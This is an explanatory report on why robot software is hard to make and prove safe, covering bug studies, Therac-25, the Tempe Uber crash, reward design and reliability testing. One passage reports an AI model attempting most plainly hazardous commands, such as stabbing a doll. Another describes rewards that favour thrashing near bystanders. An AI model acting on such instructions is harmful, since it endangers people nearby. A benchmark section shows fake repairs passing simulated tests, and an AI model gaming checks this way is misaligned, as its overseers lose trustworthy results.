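In August 2026 a humanoid robot went out of control during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that its remote-control connection reportedly failed, after which it fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Several engineers tried to restrain it and seemed to struggle to switch it off. Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* gives a similar account and describes a second humanoid at the conference that picked up too much speed in a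 running test, could not stop or turn, and crashed into a protective barrier.

Neither outlet reports a manufacturer's explanation, so the case can't be counted as a proven programming error. A lost radio link may not have caused the thrashing either. But if the reports are right, the robot's control loop was still running, so a watchdog on that loop would not have timed out. The robot would have needed a separate timer to check for signals from the remote, and a response to losing them that also worked when it was lying on its back.

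### Collections of real errors

Several groups of researchers have collected errors that developers found and recorded in robot software. One of these collections, ROBUST, contains 221 errors, of which 106 had no meaningful effect on the robot as a whole. Many of these prevented someone from building or installing the software, so the robot never moved. Another 44 made a robot behave incorrectly, for example moving in the wrong direction or at the wrong speed, and 26 left it unresponsive to its operator.

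Some errors may belong to both groups, so the two groups most likely to put a person at risk contain between 44 and 70 errors, or 20 to 32 percent. That share is only a rough guide to danger, because the collection covers small wheeled robots as well as industrial arms, and the same mistake matters far more in an arm. A further group of 42 errors disabled some function, which is harmless if the function is a camera display but not if it is collision detection. The labels are also imperfect. Timperley and colleagues checked a sample of 30 errors and found a wrong or missing label on six.

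The drone collections are more alarming, partly because of how the researchers chose their cases. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues examined 228 errors that ArduPilot's developers had corrected, and judged that 205 of them changed the vehicle's behaviour. They had left out errors that only stopped the program from compiling, which make up much of ROBUST, and a change of behaviour could be as harmless as a drone that failed to start. *Avis* (2021) reviewed 394 reports on ArduPilot and PX4 and kept 215 after removing duplicates, false reports and others that did not qualify. The worst of those errors made a drone crash or fly away. Wang and colleagues collected 569 errors from the same two programs. Most could have occurred in almost any program, but 168 were classed as specific to drones, with causes such as wrong limits, misused formulas and software that did not match the hardware.

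*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of errors in robots that use AI models to plan or move. It covers 885 errors from 80 projects, including software from Nvidia and from Unitree, the maker of the G1 humanoid. It includes 170 crashes, 89 cases of unexpected motion such as jittering arms, and 42 conflicts or collisions, some of which happened only in simulation. In another 104 cases, the AI model produced output that the rest of the software could not handle properly. These robots can also have the older kinds of errors, because a learned controller still depends on ordinary code to read its sensors and pass on its commands.

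All of these studies depend on public records. Liao and colleagues had to leave out Tesla's Optimus humanoid because its code is secret. A company's private list of errors could look better or worse than the public ones. The counts also cover what an error did to a machine, not whether it injured anybody.

Simulation could have revealed most of the ArduPilot errors. Only 10 of the 228 errors required physical hardware, 22 depended on surroundings such as wind, and 13 appeared only when events coincided. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues had expected simulation to miss most of them, because robots work in a messy physical world that a simulator reproduces only crudely. However, 81 errors appeared only under particular settings, so a tester would have to try many combinations to find them. The list also includes only errors that somebody had already found, so subtle ones may be missing. ArduPilot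 has a fairly simple control loop, and the researchers warn that errors in more complex robots may be harder to reproduce.

Developers often don't write the tests that would catch such errors. Of the 156 errors in ROBUST that appeared when the software started or ran, developers included a test with the fix for only 15. One reason is that correct movement is hard to define. A calculator test can compare the result with the right answer, but a robot can cross a room by many acceptable paths, and a test that checks only for collisions would pass a robot that never moves.

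*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) shows that simulated tests can miss faulty repairs. The benchmark contains 33 real errors in ROS navigation software and tests each repair by driving a simulated robot. For 11 of the errors, Tuzikov wrote a fake repair that hid the failure without correcting its cause, and all 11 passed. Statistically comparing the robot's movements with those of a properly repaired robot caught four of the fakes without rejecting any of five genuine repairs. A looser threshold caught seven but rejected one genuine repair. The remaining fakes differed from real repairs in ways the recorded measurements did not capture, so running the simulation more often would not have exposed them.

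### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-documented case of programming errors injuring people involves a medical machine that was not a robot. In 1982, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited introduced the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from their injuries.

The machine could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the target into the beam for X-rays and out of it for electrons. The patient was safe only if the beam's strength matched the turntable's position.

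At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished within the roughly eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays and did not register the change, while another part put the turntable in the position for electrons. The strong beam hit the patient directly. This error, a race condition, appeared only when an experienced operator typed quickly. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which gave her no useful information. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose. The same error fatally injured another patient at the hospital three weeks later.

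An overflow caused an accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position whenever the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the button when the counter was at zero.

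An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are devices that keep a machine from operating unless its parts are in a safe position. The manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Users of the Therac-20 later discovered that its program contained the same race condition as the one in Tyler, but on that machine the error only blew fuses. People had taken the Therac-20's good record as evidence that its program was safe, when it was really evidence that the interlocks worked. A robot designer makes the same mistake by replacing a mechanical clutch with a force limit in software and citing the safe history of the older arm.

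### Errors that an attacker triggers

In normal use, chance determines whether a robot receives the input that triggers an error. Suppose an error appears only when one 32-bit sensor reading has a particular value. If the readings were random and arrived 1,000 times a second, that value would occur about once in 50 days. If the error required two such readings to have particular values at the same moment, the average wait would be nearly 600 million years, and an engineer could reasonably ignore the risk. But an attacker who knows about the error and can write to the robot's inputs could trigger it by sending the two values once. Estimates of how often a robot will fail in normal use are therefore a poor guide to what it will do under attack.

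Robot software has many such openings. Of the 33 errors in Tuzikov's benchmark, 17 came from programs that accepted a setting they should have rejected. In one case, someone could set a number to zero while the robot was running, and the program would divide by it. An operator would rarely enter that value by accident. Automated scans of ArduPilot found 889 defects over four years, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), though an attacker can't necessarily use every defect a scan finds.

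Security researchers have taken control of real robots. In 2017 a team from the Polytechnic University of Milan and the security company Trend Micro showed that an intruder could alter a factory arm's movements and make the operator's display show a false state. In 2025 two researchers published flaws in several Unitree robots, including the G1, that let someone nearby take over the robot's computer. The compromised robot could then attack others within wireless range. Neither demonstration hurt anyone, but an attack that spreads between robots could injure several people at once, whereas robots have so far injured people one at a time.

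AI has made such flaws much easier to find. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the year's total for all kinds of software had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so defenders face about twice as many exploited flaws.

The same tools can help the defenders, because most repairs are small. *Robo-SWE* (2026) collects repair tasks from public robot projects, in which the developers' own corrections changed a median of 30 lines. Finding the right lines is the difficult part. When Tuzikov gave three leading AI models one attempt at each of the 33 navigation errors, the models repaired between 24 and 36 percent. They succeeded about two-thirds of the time when the repair only had to keep the program from crashing, but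 only 22 percent of the time when the test checked the robot's behavior.

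## Situations the designers did not foresee

A robot whose program has no programming errors can still injure someone if the specification left out the situation the robot is in. Suppose a company specifies that its delivery robot must stop for any standing or walking person within two metres. The programmers write exactly that, and tests confirm it. Then the robot meets a man kneeling to tie his shoe and drives into him. Comparing the program with its specification could not have revealed the problem, because the program matched it.

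### Flawed requirements

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who also investigated the Therac-25 accidents, thinks gaps like this cause most accidents involving software. She argues in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that such accidents almost always stem from flawed requirements (the statements of what the software must do) and rarely from coding mistakes.

Leveson's lecture slides include the 1993 landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw. The aircraft's software blocked the thrust reversers during flight, because opening them in the air can be fatal. It used the wheels to detect whether the aircraft had landed. The wheels skimmed over water on the runway, and the left ones came down about nine seconds after the right. For those seconds the software treated the aircraft as airborne, and the pilots couldn't use the reversers to slow down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway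 and two people died. The software worked as designed, but its designers had defined a landing too narrowly.

Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, found similar weaknesses behind several losses, including complacency about software and poor communication. One well-known loss of this kind was the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, whose designers had concluded that a certain speed value would always fit in a 16-bit number. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster. The number overflowed, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

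These cases are not a random sample, and not every accident fits. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied figures in pound-force seconds instead of the newton-seconds its specification correctly required. It can also be hard to tell a coding error from a missing requirement. The Therac-25's race condition could be called a coding error, or a failure to require that the machine register a correction typed within eight seconds. The low share of coding errors in the study of fatal accidents that the National Research Council cited supports Leveson more strongly than these cases do, because it doesn't depend on her choice of examples.

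### Known and unknown situations

Carmakers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers harm from a vehicle that has no malfunction but misperceives its surroundings or has an incomplete specification. An example in a draft of the standard (ISO, 2021) is a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs because nobody specified what it should do about them. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as broken electronics and programming errors, and assumes that the intended function is safe.

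The standard sorts situations by whether the manufacturer knows about them and whether they make the vehicle behave dangerously. A car slowing down ahead on a dry road would normally be known and safe. Low sun that blinds the camera is a known hazard once engineers have listed it. There are also situations nobody has thought of, and the vehicle would handle only some of them well. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the manufacturer must explicitly evaluate the risk from known hazardous situations and reduce it to an acceptable level. For unknown ones, the manufacturer must show through statistical testing that the risk is low enough.

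*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of safety work on a vehicle. Engineers start from the specification, look for ways the vehicle could cause harm, and decide how much risk may remain. They search for weaknesses and the conditions that would expose them, then change the design or restrict the vehicle's use, for example by ruling out driving in snow. Next they test the known situations and look for unknown ones, mainly by driving on real roads. Before release they write the argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and afterwards they monitor the vehicles in use.

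Deciding how much risk may remain usually requires a comparison. In the standard's example, an automatic emergency brake must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 such collisions, they average one per 2 million kilometres, so the system could brake without cause at most once in that distance.

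*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how an unknown hazardous situation becomes a known one when testers discover it. The list of known hazards grows as testing continues, but nobody can count how many are missing from it. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous situations exist. Even an exact count would not be enough to judge the risk, because one missed situation that occurs daily can be worse than a thousand that almost never occur. It is also hard to estimate how often a situation occurs if nobody has seen it.

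*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before release. The duty to monitor vehicles after release partly answers this objection, because it allows for gaps found later. But a gap found that way has already exposed someone to danger. The standard also applies only to road vehicles, so makers of humanoid robots need not follow it.

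### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a driverless car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software did in the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
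|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
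| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to work out which way she was moving, so after each change it often treated her as stationary. If the classification then held for a moment, the software assumed that she was travelling along the lane like other traffic. It could have predicted that she would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

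The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second the software was supposed to check the danger while the human operator took over, but it gave no alert. After the delay, another rule allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely, and by then it would not. The software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

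Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and allowed it to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Even within these limits, the car could have stopped from 72 km/h in about 42 metres, so a command to brake a little over two seconds before impact, or earlier, would have saved her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained. Police calculated that the car was physically capable of braking at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. Because real brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

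Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The operator was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that if the operator had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

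The car's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The city counted 66 pedestrians there on one day in June, probably more than usual because of a concert nearby. Any human driver knows that people sometimes cross away from a crosswalk, so such crossings would have belonged on the list of known dangers under ISO 21448. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake hard even if that can only make a collision less severe.

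### What training does

The NTSB could identify the rules that failed in Uber's car because people had written them. A learned controller has no hand-written rules for its movements. It is usually a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers choose the form of the calculation, and training sets its parameters. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots still follow scripted routines or a remote operator.

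Engineers can train a controller by demonstration. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes how a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and engineers train a model on the recordings. The training adjusts the model's parameters until its commands resemble the person's.

Another way is reinforcement learning, which engineers often use for walking and balance. A simulated robot tries many movements, and a formula gives it a reward at each step. Training looks for parameters θ that make the average total reward as large as possible:

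J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the number of steps, and E means the average over all simulated attempts. A consequence that does not affect the reward has no influence on the result, and neither does a situation that never occurs in the simulation.

Anyone with a copy of the controller can find out what it will do in a given state by entering the numbers and running it. But nobody can try every state, because even the angles and speeds of a G1's 29 joints can combine in far too many ways. Parnas gave the same reason for ordinary software. Reading the parameters does not help much, because a single command may depend on thousands of them, and none of them represents a situation such as "person on the left".

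A robot that performs well in training can still fail in situations unlike those it was trained on. The formulas y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) give identical results at 0, 1 and 2, but at 4 they give 4 and 28. Someone who had tested a machine only at the first three points could not tell which formula it contained. Engineers reduce this problem by varying the friction, weights and pushes in the simulation, so that fewer real situations are very different from those in training, but they still miss some. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost any surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet, which led the company to buy a lot of carpets.

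### A reward that leaves out bystanders

Suppose engineers train a humanoid to get up after a fall. Each simulated attempt lasts ten seconds and earns one point for every second the robot is standing. Thrashing its limbs gets the robot up in two seconds and earns 8 points, while rolling over carefully takes five seconds and earns 5, so training will favour thrashing. The simulation contains no bystanders, so the scoring doesn't penalise movements that would kick one.

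Adding an effective penalty is difficult. Suppose the engineers put a bystander within reach in 1 percent of the attempts and subtract 100 points for a kick. Even if thrashing always hits the bystander, its average score falls by only one point, to 7, which is still higher than the careful movement's score. The penalty would have to exceed 300 points before the careful movement scored higher. And if the controller receives only joint angles and the tilt of the body, it can't detect whether anyone is there, so it can't thrash in an empty room and move carefully in a crowded one. It may be simpler to penalise fast limb movements everywhere and accept a robot that gets up slowly.

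Something like this may have happened in early 2026, when a Unitree G1 lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. Futurism describes footage in which a man, apparently the robot's operator, tries to catch it. The robot falls, thrashes and strikes him in the nose, which bleeds heavily. Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot company, blamed reinforcement learning, which he said had trained the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up.

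Chen says he works for a competitor, and his explanation is not a finding from Unitree or an investigator. Futurism thought it plausible because G1s in other videos often thrash after falling, though not always. But the same movements could come from a walking controller that was still running while the robot lay on the ground, a position its training may never have included. If the reward was at fault, engineers would have to change it and train again, whereas a walking controller could hand over to a separate program for falls. In either case, the man was hurt while doing what most people would do when a machine falls over beside them.

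### How often learned controllers succeed

Published measurements mostly count completed tasks. One of the best recent results comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids running the model picked metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays on active production lines in Hungary and Germany. They succeeded 96 percent of the time in what DeepMind called a pilot test. The models had already had a few weeks of additional training, so the setting was not entirely unfamiliar.

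Success rates are lower when a general-purpose language model directs the robot in an unfamiliar scene. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which nine models wrote code to direct a simulated G1 while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task before the rooms and lighting were changed. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

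The results behind that average varied widely by task. Astra succeeded on every attempt at four tasks, including steering around packages in a warehouse and playing a toy piano. If each task had ten attempts, those four account for 40 of the 61 successes, and Astra succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 attempts. None of the nine models put any laundry into a washing machine. In a separate experiment, seven of them broke a dish at least once after being told that it was fragile.

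The result also depends on how engineers connect the model to the robot. In tests from July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move. Laurente-Ticong describes another experiment in which the evaluation firm Robocurve changed only the control software around Astra. The robot arms then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five of ten.

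Speed may matter more for safety. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, paused for seconds at a time between movements. A person walks about 4 metres in three seconds. A robot that relied on such a model to notice people would need a much faster system to avoid hitting them.

### Failed tasks and dangerous movements

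At 96 percent success, a robot fails about 40 times in 1,000 tasks. If failures are independent, a batch of 1,000 tasks will usually contain between 28 and 52 of them, and the robot has less than a 2 percent chance of completing 100 tasks in a row without a failure. A robot that handled one part every 30 seconds would get through 1,000 parts in a little over eight hours, so it would fail about 40 times per shift.

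Most of these would probably be harmless. A bracket ends up in the wrong slot or on the floor, and somebody picks it up. But a robot can also complete its task and hit someone on the way. If a is the share of failed tasks that include a dangerous movement, and b is the share of successful ones, the overall share is

0.04 × a + 0.96 × b.

Suppose one in 1,000 failed tasks includes a dangerous movement, but only one in 10,000 successful tasks does. The successes would still produce more than twice as many dangerous movements as the failures, because there are so many more successes. The 96 percent success rate does not measure how often either kind of task includes a dangerous movement, so it cannot show whether the robot is safe.

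DeepMind did publish one figure closer to the question. Infobae reports that checking the robot's reasoning as it acts raised the safe completion of tasks by 43 percent when people were nearby. A completion rate can't exceed 100 percent, so without this check the robot must have completed at most 70 percent of these tasks safely. The rest would include tasks it merely failed to finish, so even this figure is hard to translate into a risk of injury.

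A robot can be dangerous because it succeeds at its task. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that Robocurve connected AI models to two robot arms and gave them plainly hazardous instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll or heating a gas canister. GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of 100 and completed 62 percent. Many attempts failed because of clumsiness or overheated hardware, so a more capable robot would have done more harm.

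### The case for learned controllers

Hand-written programs also cope badly with situations their designers did not foresee. The rules that discarded the woman's earlier positions and held back the brakes in Tempe were chosen deliberately. A programmer has to anticipate each kind of disturbance or write a general rule that happens to cover it. Training can expose a controller to millions of varied pushes, slips and stumbles, which no one could describe one by one.

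This has worked especially well for walking. In 2020 researchers at ETH Zurich and their colleagues trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, entirely in simulation, using only rigid ground. The real robot walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water, none of which was in the simulation, and it coped with ground where a conventional controller failed. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the humanoids in the Mercedes-Benz trial corrected deviations without human help. A fixed routine would have needed a rule for each way a bracket can lie in a bin.

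A learned controller can cause fewer injuries than a hand-written one even if its failures are wilder. In a hypothetical case, a humanoid with a hand-written controller falls ten times in 1,000 hours and hurts someone in 1 percent of the falls. With a learned controller, it falls once in the same period, but it thrashes and hurts someone in 5 percent of falls. The learned controller would cause half as many injuries. Nobody has published these rates for a real humanoid, so it is not known which kind of controller would injure fewer people. Designers can also combine the approaches by having a learned controller select the movements while a separate, simpler monitor limits their speed and force.

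## What testing and backup programs can show

The most direct way to learn how often a robot makes a dangerous movement is to run it and count those movements. A test with no dangerous failures is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how long the test lasted.

### How long a test has to be

Suppose dangerous failures arrive at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that none occurs in t hours is

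e^(−rt).

A robot that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37 percent chance of getting through a 1,000-hour test without a failure, so a clean test of that length proves little. Testers usually want a test so long that a robot with a failure rate of r would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt = 3.0, so the test must last

t = 3/r.

If the robot runs for about 3/r hours without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its rate of such failures is below r per hour. For 99 percent confidence, they need 4.6/r hours. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin 2015) gives the same multiples for devices that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, where testers count demands instead of hours.

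The 95 percent means that a robot that only just misses the target would fail the test 19 times out of 20. The probability that a particular robot meets the target also depends on the evidence of its reliability before the test.

For a target of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the test requires 30 million failure-free hours, which would take one robot working eight hours a day more than 10,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots working the same hours would accumulate 80,000 hours a day and finish in about a year. For a target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the same fleet would need about 100 years.

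The stricter target is reasonable. If 100,000 humanoids, roughly China's expected output for 2026, each worked eight hours a day, they would run for about 290 million hours a year in total. They would have about 29 dangerous failures a year at a rate of one per 10 million hours, but only one every three or four years at a rate of one per billion.

A test with one failure can still give the same confidence if the total testing time rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r hours and nobody changes the program. But a company that has just seen its robot do something dangerous will want to correct the program's error, which makes it a different program from the one tested.

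### Butler and Finelli's table

Aviation faced this problem long before robotics. US rules for airliners allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined whether testing could show that a program meets such a limit. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. They calculated how long testers running copies of the system day and night would have to wait, on average, to see one failure.

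| Copies on test | Expected test time (years) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 114,155 |
| 100 | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 114 |

Even these times are too short, because one failure is not enough for a confident estimate. By the 3/r rule, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without failing.

Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, which is to plot how a program improves as programmers test and correct it, then extend the curve. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first correction to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For five other programs, finding the last error would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

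### Why debugging slows down

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion and explained why debugging yields less and less. They used a statistical model to estimate the average time to the next failure of a command and control system. The estimate was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of testing, and 1,054 seconds after 130 failures and 74,364 seconds. Total testing time had increased nearly 12 times, but the estimated time to the next failure had increased less than four times.

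Errors that appear often tend to be found first, so each remaining error takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the errors each appeared only once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reproduces the figures, in which only about 1 percent of errors or fewer appeared as often as once every 19 months.

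A single error that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation hardly matters in one machine. But a program with 1,000 such errors would fail about every five years, and correcting one would lower the failure rate by only 0.1 percent. In a fleet of 10,000 robots working eight hours a day, each such error would cause a failure about every 18 months.

A mechanical engineer can often shorten a test by making it harsher. If a steel arm holds 40 kg, it will also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this shortcut doesn't work for software. As Parnas had argued, a program that handles two inputs correctly may still fail on an input between them, so testers can't interpolate. Software also usually has no scale of "stress" on which passing a hard test guarantees passing the easier ones.

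In their own review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. Requirements had even become stricter: the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than an earlier reactor's. They also explained that the limit on what can be shown depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Other engineers had often cited them, wrongly, for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. A few lines of code that switch off a motor, for example, allow stronger claims than a humanoid's whole control system.

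### What undoes the evidence

A long operating record applies only to the version of the program that produced it. A correction usually helps, but it can also introduce a new error, and the earlier record doesn't limit how bad that error could be. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat a program as new after every correction and count only the hours of operation since then.

This rule severely limits what a company can show if it updates its robots every month. A fleet of 10,000 robots accumulates 2.4 million hours in 30 days. If it has no dangerous failure in that time, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 800,000 hours. The count restarts with the next update, so the company can never show a rate close to one in 10 million hours, however many years the fleet operates.

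Starting from zero may be too strict if the update only changed the colour of a status light. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a statistical method for driverless cars that keeps part of the old evidence after a software update, a retraining or a move to a new city, which reduces the new testing needed. Somebody still has to judge how much the change could have mattered, and this is especially hard for a learned controller because retraining can alter millions of parameters at once.

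The evidence also depends on the operational profile, the mix of situations a robot meets and how often each occurs. Suppose a humanoid mishandles one in 100,000 encounters with a crawling child. In a warehouse it never meets one, and its fleet runs for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. That record would be accurate, but it would not be evidence of the robot's safety in a home with a baby. There it might have two such encounters an hour, and would then fail dangerously about once in 50,000 hours.

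Some changes in the profile are harder to notice. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Testing with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence, however many hours it ran.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the calculation itself, because it assumes that a program is equally likely to fail at any time. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fails on 29 February 2020. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. The timer that shut down the Palmdale air traffic control system supports this doubt, since it would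 not have run out during a one-hour test, however many tests were run.

Littlewood defends the use of probability on the grounds that the inputs that trigger errors arrive unpredictably. That seems right for a robot in a busy street but wrong for a clock or a counter. Where Daniels and Tudor are right, 3/r hours of testing is too few, so their objection further limits what testing can show.

### Why a copy is a poor backup

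Engineers protect machines against broken parts by installing spares. If each of two computers has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking during a mission, and they break independently, the chance that both will break is one in a million. The chances can't be multiplied this way for a programming error, because two copies of a program that receive the same inputs will produce the same error.

Ariane 5 had such a backup. The rocket carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one active and one ready to take over. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the same number overflowed in both units. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped one 72-millisecond cycle later, leaving no working unit to switch to. The flight computer then read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they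 would go.

The designers had mainly prepared for random hardware faults, so they had specified that a unit should shut down its processor whenever its software hit an exception. That rule makes sense if one unit is broken and the other is healthy, but on this flight it shut down two units that had no hardware fault. The calculation that overflowed was not needed after lift-off. The board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until they have used the best available methods to show that it is correct.

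Two identical computers in a humanoid would be worth having, since chips and cables break. But if the balance program had a reversed sign, both computers would make the same error and the robot would fall.

### Independently written programs

The obvious remedy is to have different people write the backup. In N-version programming, which computer scientists proposed in the late 1970s, several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side and vote. With three programs that each fail on a share p of inputs, and fail independently, at least two fail together with probability

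3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli used this example to show how much the estimate depends on assuming independence. Without that assumption, they put the chance of failure in any hour between zero and about one in 100.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove shared errors. Knight and Leveson then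 ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is far too large to be chance. Shared teaching at one university does not explain it either, since each of the common errors Knight and Leveson had examined involved programs from both universities.

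Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared errors came from an ambiguous specification.

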